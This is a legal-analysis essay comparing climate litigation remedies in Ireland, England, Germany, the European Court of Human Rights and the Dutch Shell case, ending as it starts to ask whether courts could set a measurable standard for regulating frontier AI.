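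The government adopted its first plan in 2017. In climatechange.ie's *The 'surreal' Climate Case ruling, one year on*, the lawyer Andrew Jackson recalls that Friends of the Irish Environment, a small campaigning charity, had three months from the plan's adoption to challenge it, and that missing the deadline could have meant waiting five years for the next plan.

The charity mainly objected that the plan allowed emissions to rise in its early years, which would mean more carbon dioxide in total even if Ireland reached its 2050 goal. The High Court dismissed the case in 2019 because it thought the government had wide discretion and the plan was only a first step. The Supreme Court then took the appeal directly from the High Court because the matter was urgent and the two sides agreed on the science.

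Chief Justice Frank Clarke gave the Supreme Court of Ireland's judgment in *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland* on 31 July 2020. By then the charity was relying mostly on human rights, but the judges considered the Act first, because if the plan breached it, they would have to quash the plan whatever they thought about rights.

### When policy becomes law

The government argued that the plan was a statement of policy, which courts may not review. It conceded that a judge could intervene if the minister had skipped the public consultation the Act required, but argued that a judge could not review the plan's contents.

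Clarke answered that a policy becomes law once parliament enacts it. The Act left many choices to the government, such as how much farming or transport should contribute, and he accepted that courts might not be able to review them. But the Act also required the plan to specify how Ireland would reach the 2050 goal, so whether the plan "does what it says on the statutory tin" was a question of law.

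Clarke also considered a case in which, without the Act, a government announced that it would publish a plan to reach the same goal, and the plan arguably failed to do so. He said this might raise real questions about whether courts could intervene at all. A government that plans voluntarily is therefore much less exposed to this remedy than one that plans under a statute.

The government's other defence was that the charity was attacking the Act without admitting it. Clarke thought this would be true only if every possible plan under the Act had the same fault. The government could have written a more specific plan under the same Act, so the fault was in the plan.

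### What a reader must be able to judge

The Act did not specify how detailed a plan had to be, so the court worked this out from the Act's purpose. Because Parliament had required the minister to consult the public and publish the plan, Clarke inferred that people were entitled to know how the government intended to reach the goal. They could then judge whether the plan was realistic and shared the burdens fairly, and vote for somebody else if they disliked it. A plan therefore had to contain enough detail for a "reasonable and interested" member of the public to make that judgment.

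Clarke also held that a plan made in 2017 had to cover the full 33 years, rejecting the government's view that the five-year cycle let it plan five years at a time. The plan could be less detailed about the 2040s than about the next few years, and it could be revised as technology changed. In the meantime, the government had to give its best current estimate.

The 2017 plan failed this test partly by its own admission, since its introduction stated that it was neither prudent nor possible to specify measures in detail for the entire period. Clarke found significant parts of it "excessively vague or aspirational" and quoted mostly from the chapter on agriculture. Several proposals there were for further research, for example into cattle genetics and why farmers do not join environmental schemes. Others promised to "continue to improve" the sharing of knowledge with farmers. The plan also gave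 no estimate of when Ireland might use technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, or how much they might contribute. The government pointed out that nobody knew how well they would work. Clarke replied that the government had to give an estimate, with as many qualifications as it liked.

For example, a ministry could write that it will study ways to cut methane from cattle, which gives readers nothing to disagree with. If it instead wrote that it expects feed additives to cut methane by a fifth by 2035, and that it will pay farmers to keep fewer animals if the additives fall short, readers could check the plan against the evidence and ask whether farmers should bear the cost.

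The Climate Change Advisory Council, an expert body created by the same Act, had reported that Ireland was "completely off course", with emissions rising by two million tonnes a year when they should have been falling by one million. The government was free to disagree, but the judges gave the council's view significant weight. They gave much less weight to the government's more detailed 2019 climate plan, which could not make up for gaps in the statutory plan because the government had not put it through the consultation that the Act required.

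Clarke concluded that the 2017 plan fell well short and that the court should quash it. He noted that the ground was substantive, not purely procedural. If the minister had only failed to consult, the government could have held a consultation and adopted the same text again. Because the content was at fault, any new plan had to be different.

The court left voters to judge whether a plan would work. A plan might therefore pass the test even if experts thought its measures hopeless, as long as it described them in enough detail for readers to reach the same view.

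### Why the rights arguments failed

The charity had also relied on the rights to life and bodily integrity in the Irish constitution and on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention. It lost these arguments on standing, the rule about who may bring a claim, because Irish law normally lets people sue only over their own rights and the charity, as a company, has no life or body.

There are exceptions. The Supreme Court had once let an organisation sue on behalf of the unborn, who could never go to court themselves, and the High Court had let a prison reform group sue for prisoners with psychiatric illnesses. Clarke saw no similar barrier to individuals suing here, since practically anyone in Ireland could have brought the climate claim. The charity explained that it wanted to spare individuals the risk of paying the costs of a lost case, but he answered that it could have supported them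 in some other way. The Convention arguments failed along with the constitutional ones because they rested on similar personal rights. Urgenda, also an organisation, had faced no such barrier to suing for others under Dutch law.

Clarke also discussed a constitutional right to a healthy environment, which the constitution does not mention but a High Court judge had recognised in 2017. He reasoned that such a right was unnecessary if it added nothing to the rights to life and bodily integrity, and that if it did go further, nobody had explained how far. He noted that most countries with such a right had written it into their constitutions, which let the public debate its wording. The charity's lawyers had accepted that the right would make no difference in this case.

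None of this affected the result, because the government had never disputed the charity's standing to argue that the plan broke the Act. But relying on the Act limited what the charity could win. The judges did not decide whether Ireland was cutting its emissions fast enough, so they did not rule on the charity's main complaint, the rise in emissions in the early years.

Clarke left open whether an individual could bring the rights claim. In 2024, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Irish legal scholars Kelleher and Jackson argued that the Supreme Court would have to revisit its conclusions. Friends of the Irish Environment has since relied on *KlimaSeniorinnen* in a challenge to the 2024 climate plan, according to a presentation by Godfrey (2025).

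### The Irish plan that survived

In 2021 parliament amended the Act to set a goal of climate neutrality by 2050, with a 51 per cent cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030. Carbon budgets now limit total emissions in each five-year period, and ceilings divide each budget among sectors such as transport and industry. The government must publish a climate action plan every year.

The ruling deserves little credit for the 2030 target, because the parties that formed a government in June 2020, a month before the judgment, had already agreed to cut emissions by an average of 7 per cent a year, or roughly half over a decade. The court more plausibly influenced the rules about plans. A plan must now contain a roadmap of actions for each sector, and the minister must "ensure" that it is consistent with the carbon budgets.

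Friends of the Irish Environment challenged the 2023 plan under these rules, arguing that the government had not quantified its measures well enough to show that they would keep Ireland within the budget for 2021 to 2025. The High Court dismissed the claim on 7 February 2025. Mr Justice Richard Humphreys found that the 2023 plan had "considerably more detail" than the 2017 plan, as reported in The Irish Times' *High Court rejects environmental group's challenge to Government's 2023 climate plan* (2025). He thought the charity had not engaged with that detail, either in its pleadings or through expert witnesses.

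The Court of Appeal agreed on 19 March 2026. The charity had argued that "ensure" meant making compliance virtually certain. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the court held that the measures need a realistic basis in evidence and must be capable, if the government carries them out fully, of achieving roughly the projected cuts. They may depend on ongoing research if it has a realistic prospect of success. The legal reporting service Decisis reports that the court heard the case although later plans had replaced the disputed one, because annual plans would otherwise always expire before an appeal.

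The two lawsuits show that a detailed plan is much harder to challenge than a vague one. Any careful reader could see that the 2017 plan promised research instead of measures, but showing that a long list of quantified measures does not add up takes someone who can redo the calculation. The charity had reports from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Advisory Council that called the 2023 plan inadequate, but the High Court wanted expert evidence as well, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Government of Ireland*. The council's reports had carried considerable weight in the 2020 ruling. The difference is partly fair, because a report that Ireland will miss its targets does not prove that the plan was unlawful when the government adopted it. Still, the need for expert evidence makes this remedy expensive for a small organisation.

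On 1 July 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, which is still pending. According to Irish Legal News' *Climate Action Plan challenge reaches Supreme Court*, the charity wants the court to clarify how far the government must quantify, justify or explain its measures. If the judges require more of the government, the 2020 standard could become a test of whether the plan's arithmetic is sound.

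Ireland's emissions have fallen since 2020, though far too slowly for the 2030 target. The EPA's *Ireland's greenhouse gas emissions decrease by 2.2% in 2025* (2026) provisionally puts the country 1.1 million tonnes under its first carbon budget of 295 million. Transport and industry each exceeded their ceilings by more than 8 per cent. The Irish Examiner's *Nearly all of Ireland's economic sectors on course to miss emission reduction* reports that emissions fell by 14.5 per cent from 2018 to 2025. The EPA (2026) expects a cut of at most 25 per cent by 2030, about half the target. It projects that Ireland will exceed its second budget of 200 million tonnes by 53 to 82 million, and the excess counts against the next budget.

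### England: what the minister knew

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 also sets five-year carbon budgets. The minister must prepare policies that, in the minister's view, will enable the country to meet the budgets, and report those policies to Parliament. Because this duty depends on the minister's own opinion, English judges have examined how ministers formed it.

Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the UK government's 2021 Net Zero Strategy in the High Court, and on 18 July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled for them. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the emissions cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 carbon budget. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the package would work or how the government might make up the remaining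 5 per cent. The report to Parliament didn't explain the gap either. The judge left the strategy in place and ordered a new report by the end of March 2023.

The government published its Carbon Budget Delivery Plan a day before that deadline. The quantified policies now covered about 97 per cent of the cuts needed. The same groups sued again, and on 3 May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon upheld four of their five grounds, according to The Irish Times' *UK government's climate action plan is unlawful, high court rules* (2024). The minister had approved the plan assuming that the government would deliver every policy in full, and officials had not given him enough information about how likely each policy was to fall short.

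This mattered because a minister who sees only the total officials hope for may think a plan is nearly complete when it is likely to fall well short. Suppose a plan's policies would together deliver 97 per cent of the necessary cuts if they all worked as hoped, but each is likely to achieve only four fifths of its expected cuts. The plan would then deliver about 78 per cent.

The government had to write a third document. After getting an extension to the court's deadline, it published the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan on 29 October 2025, four years after the original strategy. The plan covers the same budgets, up to 2037. The two judgments probably improved what officials tell ministers, since a plan that ignores the risk of failure can now be challenged in court. But neither judge decided that the policies themselves were too weak, and a well-informed minister may still lawfully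 take an optimistic view, provided it is rational.

### Germany: whether the measures add up

German judges went further, in a case that began soon after the *Neubauer* amendments. The Federal Climate Change Act requires the government to adopt a climate programme of measures for meeting the Act's targets. Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that the October 2023 programme would not achieve the 65 per cent cut in emissions that the Act requires by 2030. In May 2024 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg agreed, and the government appealed.

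The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) dismissed the appeal on 29 January 2026, which ended the case in the association's favour. In the headnotes to *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026), the court states that the national targets are binding and that an environmental association may sue to have a programme supplemented. According to osna.fm's *German Court Orders Government to Expand 2023 Climate Plan*, the judges found that the government's forecasts were faulty and that a gap of 200 million tonnes remained, which is nearly a third of Germany's annual emissions.

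Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked the judges to order the government to add measures until the programme was sufficient, rather than to quash it. Such an order avoids the risk that annulment leaves a country without a plan, and the government cannot comply just by explaining the same measures better. The government still chooses which measures to add. This is close to a result order, except that parliament had already set the number.

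| Ruling | What the judges examined | Fault they found | What the government had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2020 | What a reader could learn from the plan | No real account of how to reach the 2050 goal | Write a different plan |
| England, 2022 | What the minister knew and told Parliament | No figures for each policy, and an unexplained gap of 5% | Write a new report by March 2023 |
| England, 2024 | Whether the minister had weighed the risk of policies failing | An assumption that every policy would succeed | Write a new plan |
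| Ireland, 2025 and 2026 | Whether the claimant had proved the plan inadequate | None | Nothing, pending a further appeal |
| Germany, 2024 and 2026 | Whether the measures would meet the targets | Faulty forecasts and a gap of 200 million tonnes | Add enough measures to meet them |

The stricter test has not ended the dispute. The government drew up a new programme in 2026, which critics say is also inadequate, citing an assessment of the draft by the country's official Council of Experts on Climate Change. According to a Bundestag paper, they also say that a planned law on buildings and a delay to the 2035 ban on registering new combustion cars would weaken the programme. Deutsche Umwelthilfe has threatened to enforce the judgment and wants measures such as a motorway speed limit, according to osna.fm's *DUH Threatens Court Enforcement Over 200‑Mt CO₂ Gap*. It has also formally applied to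 the government for a programme that keeps emissions within the yearly limits up to 2040, not just 2030. German courts can fine an authority that ignores a judgment, but only by tens of thousands of euros at a time, so the government mainly risks more bad publicity and another lost case.

### More paper, and what it is worth

A sceptic could argue that quashing a plan does not reduce the danger, because the government only has to write another, and civil servants can write a longer one without closing a power station. The British cases support this. Between the first plan and the second, the share of the necessary cuts that officials could account for rose by only two percentage points, and the groups were back in court within months. In Ireland the plans became far more detailed, but the country remained on course to miss its 2030 target by about half.

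The usual reply is that only a specific plan can be enforced. Irish law offers the best test, because since 2021 section 15 of the Climate Act has required public bodies to act consistently with the latest climate plan, "in so far as practicable". The planning commission had refused permission for a wind farm in County Laois that conflicted with the local development plan. The developer, Coolglass, sued, and the High Court quashed the refusal. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that result because the commission had not considered whether section 15 obliged it to consider granting permission despite the conflict. A national plan thus helped to overturn a decision about a particular wind farm. The 2017 plan could hardly have done so, because so much of it consisted of promises to investigate.

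The developer won a fresh decision rather than a permit, because the commission may refuse again if it gives proper reasons. The duty has also disappointed campaigners. Arthur Cox reports that the High Court later upheld permission for a data centre in County Clare, partly because the judge considered its emissions after mitigation and offsetting rather than its gross emissions.

Parliament can also remove the duty, for example when the government wants an exemption for a particular project. In a report on Irish climate policy, Áine Ryall (2026) of University College Cork notes that two laws passed in 2026, on passenger numbers at Dublin Airport and on critical infrastructure, create exemptions from section 15. Judges who enforce a statute can do little about this, because the separation of powers that justified their ruling also lets parliament change the law.

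The sceptic is therefore right about quashing on its own, and the reply depends on laws that attach consequences to the plan. Some evidence suggests that such laws help. When the Irish government asked which policies had worked best, Friends of the Earth (2026) put the binding framework of the Climate Act first. The EPA was then projecting, for the first time, that Ireland would come close to meeting a carbon budget. But the group campaigned for that framework and has an interest in praising it, and cheaper renewable power would probably have cut some of the emissions anyway.

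Publishing a detailed plan also informs voters, even if no one enforces the plan. Because Ireland now has yearly figures and sector ceilings, anyone can see that transport is 8 per cent over its limit, and the climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, has had to admit publicly that the country will achieve only about half of its 2030 target. The court in 2020 wanted voters to have this kind of information, though they may ignore it or decide that they prefer cheaper petrol.

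## A finding of breach without a specific order: KlimaSeniorinnen

In 2021 the Brussels Court of First Instance declared a breach but did not specify what would count as compliance. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights also declined to order Switzerland to take any particular measure, but it listed what an adequate climate policy must contain, so others could check Swiss policy against that list.

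### The breach

The KlimaSeniorinnen ("senior women for the climate") are an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who argued that heatwaves put their health at particular risk. The association and four of its members first asked the Swiss authorities for stronger measures in 2016, but no Swiss court examined the substance of their complaint.

According to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024), the Grand Chamber, the Court's panel of 17 judges for its most important cases, found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that it had violated the right of access to a court. It let the association sue but rejected the four individual complaints because none of the women was affected severely enough. The Irish Supreme Court had taken almost the opposite view in 2020, favouring individuals over a charity.

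The judges criticised both Switzerland's past climate policy and its plans. Swiss law had required emissions to fall 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, but average emissions between 2013 and 2020 were only about 11 per cent lower. In 2021 voters rejected a new law with a target for 2030. Parliament then extended the old rules to the end of 2024, which left 2025 to 2030 without a statutory target.

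### The five elements

As Verfassungsblog explains, the Court gives states a reduced margin of appreciation (leeway for national authorities) in setting climate targets and a wide one in choosing policies to meet them. To judge whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court asks whether the authorities paid due regard to five needs.

| Element | What the state should do | What the judges found in Switzerland |
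|---|---|---|
| Quantified limit | Set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget up to that date, or an equivalent figure for future emissions | No budget or equivalent |
| Interim targets | Set targets and pathways that can in principle lead to the overall goal | A gap from 2025 to 2030 |
| Evidence of compliance | Show whether it is meeting the targets | A missed target for 2020 |
| Updating | Revise the targets with due diligence, using the best available evidence | No separate criticism |
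| Timely action | Make and carry out laws in good time, appropriately and consistently | Action that came too late |

The Court looks at the policy as a whole, so a state that falls short on one element does not necessarily violate the Convention. It also expects states to prepare for warming and to inform and consult the public, but the violations it found concerned only emissions and access to a court.

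Switzerland objected that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget. The judges doubted that any climate policy could be effective without a figure of this kind. They cited an estimate that, with an equal share per person, Switzerland could emit about 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2022 for a two-in-three chance of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Even if Switzerland cut its emissions by 34 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040, it would use up that amount by about 2034. The judges treated this as a sign that Swiss policy was too weak, but they did not order Switzerland to keep within that limit.

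### Between a declaration and a result order

This list places the ruling between a bare declaration and a result order. An outsider can check whether a country has a carbon budget and interim targets without deciding how large the cuts should be. Ireland's Supreme Court tested a climate plan in a similar way, but it took the required contents from a statute, whereas the Strasbourg judges derived theirs from Article 8, read in light of the Paris Agreement and the scientific evidence.

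The list tests a policy's consistency better than its ambition. Suppose a country's fair share of emissions up to 2050 is 100 units. Its parliament adopts a budget of 200, sets interim targets that add up to 200, meets them and reviews them every five years. The country would satisfy the whole list, except possibly the requirement that its budget be in line with national or global climate commitments. To decide whether 200 units are too many, a judge would need an outside benchmark for one country's share, a problem the Dutch and Belgian courts also faced.

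This limitation also makes the list widely usable. Sixteen judges from different legal systems agreed that Switzerland needed a figure, but they might never have agreed on what it should be.

### Why the Court left the measures to Switzerland

Article 46 of the Convention obliges states to abide by final judgments against them and makes the Committee of Ministers responsible for supervising compliance. The Committee consists of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states or, in practice, their deputies. The Court's judgments are mostly declaratory. A state that loses must end the violation and prevent new ones, but it normally chooses how.

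In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights said that the issues were too complex for it to be detailed or prescriptive about measures, and that Switzerland, with the help of the Committee of Ministers, was better placed to choose them. Its reasoning rests on the Convention being subsidiary, meaning that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights. The Court observed that these authorities have direct democratic legitimacy and that law and policy are hard to separate in climate cases. But it added that a policy affecting people's Convention rights is also a matter of law, which limits the national leeway.

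The Court could have been more specific, as it later was with Italy. In January 2025 it ruled in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* that Italy had failed to protect people near Naples from decades of illegal waste dumping. It gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up an independent monitoring mechanism and create a public information platform. Dumping in one region is a narrower problem than a national economy's emissions, which may explain why the judges were bolder. The orders to Italy contained no numerical target, so the Court could probably have ordered Switzerland to adopt a carbon budget without choosing its size.

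The only specific thing Switzerland had to do was pay the association €80,000 in costs.

### The Swiss response

Both chambers of parliament adopted declarations against the judgment in June 2024. The National Council, the lower house, voted 111 to 72. It accused the Court of judicial activism and said Switzerland had no reason to do anything further because it already met its human rights obligations.

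The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, took a milder position on 28 August 2024. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the council remained committed to the Convention system but criticised the Court's reading of the Convention on climate. It said Switzerland already satisfied the judgment, and it opposed wider rights for associations to sue.

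The government then sent the Committee an action report. States send the Committee an action plan to describe what they still intend to do, and an action report once they think the work is finished, so the government was in effect asking it to close the case. Claimants, campaign groups and national human rights institutions may comment on such reports. The association, three groups of NGOs and Switzerland's own human rights institution all asked the Committee to reject the report and require a plan, according to *Watch this space take 2* on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

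The Committee first reviewed the case in March 2025. In the Council of Europe's *H46-30 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), it noted that new laws had filled gaps at federal level, but asked Switzerland to demonstrate further that its method met the Court's requirements and relied on a quantified limit. Climate Case Chart's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* describes this as a decision that Switzerland was not yet complying, but the Committee's wording is more diplomatic and leaves the question open.

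Switzerland sent more detailed explanations in June, and the Committee largely accepted them in September 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the Committee "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework and closed its examination of adaptation and public consultation. On the carbon budget, it noted that Switzerland had quantified, "by a method of its choice", the future emissions corresponding to its measures and timetable.

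This wording is a large concession. A country that emits 40 million tonnes a year and plans to reach zero evenly over 25 years will emit about 500 million tonnes on the way. That total follows from the plan, and a slower plan would produce a larger one, so it cannot show whether the plan is adequate, whereas a budget based on a temperature limit can. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* complained that Switzerland still had no credible budget compatible with 1.5°C. Greenpeace supported the claimants, and its criticism is fair, but the Committee's decision does not contain it.

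The Committee kept the case open and invited Switzerland to consider creating an independent national body to monitor climate policy and make recommendations. The Federal Council replied on 30 September 2026 that it would not create one. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner 2026) describes this refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment.

The Committee published its third decision on 4 December 2026 and again refused to close the case. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026), the Committee saw "some risks" that current plans would not fully achieve the 2030 target, and asked about the state of the legal basis and any planned corrections. It welcomed an external expert report that Switzerland had commissioned on its climate policy. Since the government wants to strengthen existing instruments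 instead of creating a new body, the Committee asked what concrete steps would make this oversight effective. It will return to the case by December 2027.

### Did the declaration change anything?

Switzerland has a better formal climate framework than it had in April 2024, but little of the improvement is due to the judgment. Voters approved the Climate and Innovation Act, with its goal of net zero by 2050, in 2023. Parliament passed the electricity law in September 2023 and the revised CO₂ Act on 15 March 2024, three and a half weeks before the ruling. The laws came into force after the ruling, and the government added detailed regulations in April 2025. International IDEA also points out that the laws predate the judgment, although the Committee's 2025 decision praised Switzerland for adopting the framework "following the Court's judgment".

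The independent body is a better test, because Switzerland had not already planned one. The government declined to create it, and so far the only consequence has been another round of reporting. The Committee had asked Switzerland only to consider the idea, so the refusal did not clearly disobey anything. To help, the claimants had commissioned two studies of how such a body could work and submitted a method for calculating a fair carbon budget, according to Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026).

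The Committee has few stronger tools, and it rarely uses them. With a two-thirds majority, it can ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to comply. It has done so twice, against Azerbaijan in 2017 and Turkey in 2022, both times over a prisoner whom the state would not release. Turkey kept its prisoner, Osman Kavala, in jail even after the Court ruled against it again. A two-thirds vote against Switzerland over a climate budget is hard to imagine. The Committee's members are governments, and a strict reading of the five elements would apply to their own climate policies too.

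Supporters of declarations can still make a good case from the Swiss example. Swiss citizens vote directly on major laws, and in 2021 they rejected a climate act. If the Court had ordered a 60 per cent cut by 2030, it would have conflicted directly with that vote and given critics in parliament a much better argument. The declaration left voters free to choose the policy, and in June 2024, two months after the ruling, they approved the electricity law.

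A declaration is also easier to win once a claim is admissible, because the judges do not have to devise a workable order. Admissibility can still be difficult to establish. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* reports that the Court rejected two other climate cases as inadmissible on the day of the Swiss ruling. One came from Damien Carême, the mayor behind the *Grande-Synthe* case, who no longer lived in the town when the Court ruled.

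The judgment may matter most in national courts, which can make the kind of specific order that the Strasbourg court chose not to make. The Dutch order in the Bonaire case closely resembles the five elements and also sets a deadline. Swiss courts might have made similar use of the ruling, since they apply the Convention directly. But the Committee noted in March 2025 that the association had not asked them to reopen its original case. If it had, Swiss judges might have had to examine the substance of the government's policy for the first time.

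Switzerland paid the costs on time, answered the Committee's questions and commissioned an expert report, although its parliament had said that nothing more was necessary. Its record therefore doesn't show that governments ignore declarations. But Switzerland explained its policy more readily than it changed it, and it could do so because the Court had specified what it should explain without ordering specific measures.

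### The 2025 advisory opinions

In July 2025 two other international courts published advisory opinions on states' duties under international law in response to climate change. These opinions address general questions and do not bind any state as a judgment would, though national judges often rely on them.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, said in an opinion that a state that breaches its climate obligations must still perform them, must end the breach if it is continuing, and may have to guarantee that it will not repeat it. The state also owes full reparation, which can include compensation, if the claimant proves a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. These duties follow from the breach itself, so a court's declaration of a breach has legal consequences even if the court orders nothing. For example, a state with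 an inadequate climate plan must adopt an adequate one. But somebody still has to decide what is adequate, and the International Court of Justice did not assess any particular country. Proving causation will also be difficult when the harm comes from many countries' emissions.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights in much of Latin America and the Caribbean, recognised a right to a healthy climate. It said states must set binding targets for cutting emissions and regulate and supervise companies whose activities endanger the climate.

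It also differs from the Strasbourg court in giving detailed orders in contested cases and supervising compliance itself. In a judgment published in March 2024 on La Oroya, a Peruvian town that a smelter had polluted for decades, it ordered Peru to plan the clean-up, give the victims free medical care and revise its air quality standards. Peru must report back to the court.

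## Whether a court could find a number for frontier AI

The Dutch and Belgian judges could order a specific percentage cut in emissions because scientists and governments had already worked one out. A result order depends on such a figure more than the other remedies do, because the state has to know what it must achieve and the court has to be able to check whether it did. For frontier AI, a judge would need a measurable quantity that experts and governments broadly agree on, that rises and falls with the danger, and that the state can control.

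### Why tonnes of greenhouse gas worked

Greenhouse gas emissions met these conditions imperfectly but well enough. Industrial countries file an inventory with the United Nations every year. The doubt about whether the Netherlands had reached 25 per cent concerned a few percentage points at most.

Emissions had an unusually close tie to the harm. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands took it as undisputed that there is a direct, linear connection between human emissions and global warming. Each tonne avoided therefore slightly reduces warming, wherever it would have been emitted. Emissions of different gases can also be added together, because statisticians convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. This lets a minister compare emissions from cattle with those from a power station.

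The order covered emissions from Dutch territory, where the State had the power to close a coal plant and used it. The State's control was incomplete, because fuel prices and a pandemic also affected the result, but no government could deny responsibility for emissions on its own territory.

Agreement came from climate conferences, which had for years repeated a range of 25 to 40 per cent for emissions cuts. That agreement probably depended on the other conditions, since governments can hardly agree on a percentage of something they cannot count.

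### Shell: a duty without a number

The climate case closest to the AI problem was against a company. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and six other organisations sued Shell. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45 per cent below 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations, from the energy it buys, and from customers burning its fuel, which are by far the largest part.

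On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) quashed that order, although it agreed with the claimants about most of the law. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that this right shapes what companies owe others under the general duty of care in Dutch tort law. It thought more could be asked of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a hundred years. It rejected Shell's argument that only lawmakers may decide how much a company must cut its emissions, because neither the Dutch nor the European legislature had provided that a company owes nothing beyond the existing climate rules.

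The claim about Shell's own operations and purchased energy failed because the judges saw no threatened breach to prevent. Shell had set itself a target of cutting these emissions to 50 per cent below 2016 levels by 2030, which equals 48 per cent below 2019 levels and is a larger cut than the claimants wanted. By the end of 2023 it had already achieved a 31 per cent cut.

It was harder to set a figure for the customers' emissions. The claimants took their 45 per cent from the cut the whole world needs by 2030 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The judges accepted that figure for the world but not for Shell, because it is an average, and some sectors and countries must cut more and others less. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected emissions between 2022 and 2030 to fall by about 20 per cent in industry, 25 per cent in transport, 40 per cent in buildings and almost half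 in electricity. Shell's customers are divided among these sectors in different proportions from fuel users worldwide.

A company's emissions total can also rise because of a change that lowers global emissions. Suppose a factory emits 100 units by burning another supplier's coal, then switches to Shell's gas, which causes roughly half the emissions. Shell's total rises by about 50 units, while global emissions fall by about 50. If a court had ordered Shell to cut its total by a set percentage, the switch would count against it.

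The judges then asked whether the experts agreed on a cut for oil and gas alone. The figures before them looked like this:

| Source | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA pathway to net zero, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| The same pathway, updated in 2023 | 28% | 23% |
| United Nations Environment Programme, 2021, as the claimants calculated it | 36% | 28% |
| The European Union's climate package, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |
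| The parties' experts, as the claimants recalculated them | 28.5% to 51.7% | 30.1% to 50.5% |

Another report, from the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, called for the richest producing countries to cut output by 74 per cent and the poorest by 14. The sources were hard to compare because some measured how much fuel companies produce and others how much carbon dioxide it releases. The IEA's figures had also changed within two years. The agency worked for neither party, so the judges could still have adopted its figures, but they declined to bind one company to a forecast that the agency had never meant as a standard.

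The claimants also invoked the precautionary principle, which allows action against a danger before the science is certain. The court answered that the principle deals with uncertainty about what an activity will cause. In this case the uncertainty was about which standard applied, and the judges would not resolve that at the expense of a private party. The distinction matters for AI, where both kinds of uncertainty exist. But the court's concern about burdening a private party would be a weaker reason in a case against a government.

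### Would the order have worked?

The Court of Appeal also gave a reason for refusing that would have applied even if the experts had agreed. About two thirds of the emissions from Shell's products come from oil and gas that other companies extract and Shell resells. Shell could have obeyed the order by giving up part of this trade, and other traders would then have sold the same fuel to the same customers.

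Shell's economic expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 disturbed the oil market for only a few months. The claimants replied that Shell also owns tankers, refineries and storage, which nobody could replace quickly. The judges thought this irrelevant, since Shell could sell less fuel and still rent out its ships. The claimants also cited research suggesting that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit of lost American production. The court accepted that limits on production might work but found no evidence that a limit on one company's sales would.

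The decision can be criticized on this point because the court judged the order by the least useful way of complying with it. Dutch judges had earlier ordered the State to cut national emissions even though it could comply partly by moving them abroad. The court answered that the market can offset a limit on one seller's trade much more easily than a limit on a whole region. A similar problem would arise if a court restricted one developer's AI models while others offered equivalent ones.

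### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Milieudefensie appealed, and the Supreme Court held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the Court of Appeal had used a broad standard to find the duty and then a narrow one to decide what it required. According to Milieudefensie (2026), he called the two questions "two sides of the same normative coin". He also argued that when scientific figures differ, they form a range from which a judge can choose, as the judges did in *Urgenda*. Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch sustainability news site, reported this argument before the hearing (*Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*).

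The claimants had asked for 45 per cent, or failing that 35 or 25, and every figure in their own recalculation of the expert reports was above 25. A judge who looked for the lowest defensible number, as the Brussels Court of Appeal did for Belgium, might have settled on 25. But the IEA's figures for gas were below 25 per cent, and so were both of the figures Shell took from the European package. A factory that changes from coal to gas poses a harder problem, because it casts doubt on any minimum for a single seller. Shell's position also differed from the State's because the Dutch government had itself endorsed the climate range.

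Shell told the Dutch Supreme Court that a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). It also argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026).

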